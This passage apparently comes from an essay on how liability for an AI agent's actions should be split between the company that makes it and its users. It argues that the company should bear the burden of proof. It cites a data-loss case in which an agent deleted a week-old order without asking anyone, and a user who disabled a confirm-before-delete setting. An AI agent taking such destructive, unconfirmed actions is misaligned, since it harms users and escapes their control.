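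A better argument is that some of what jurors attribute to the AI is the user's doing. A general-purpose agent does what its user asks, with the permissions its user grants. If the user had turned off a setting that makes the agent ask before deleting files, the deletion would look like the agent's decision even though the user had removed the safeguard. The employee comparison also favours users less in that situation, because the user gives the orders. A business that sets up an agent to deal with its customers is in much the same position as Air Canada.

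The company should therefore bear the AI's share by default, but be free to prove that a particular choice by the user explains part of what the AI did. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would not be enough, since it is not a choice by the user. This rule would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the system's records and can change how the system works. In the data-loss case, the company could point to the password and the vague request, but it would also have to explain why its agent could delete a week-old order without asking anyone.
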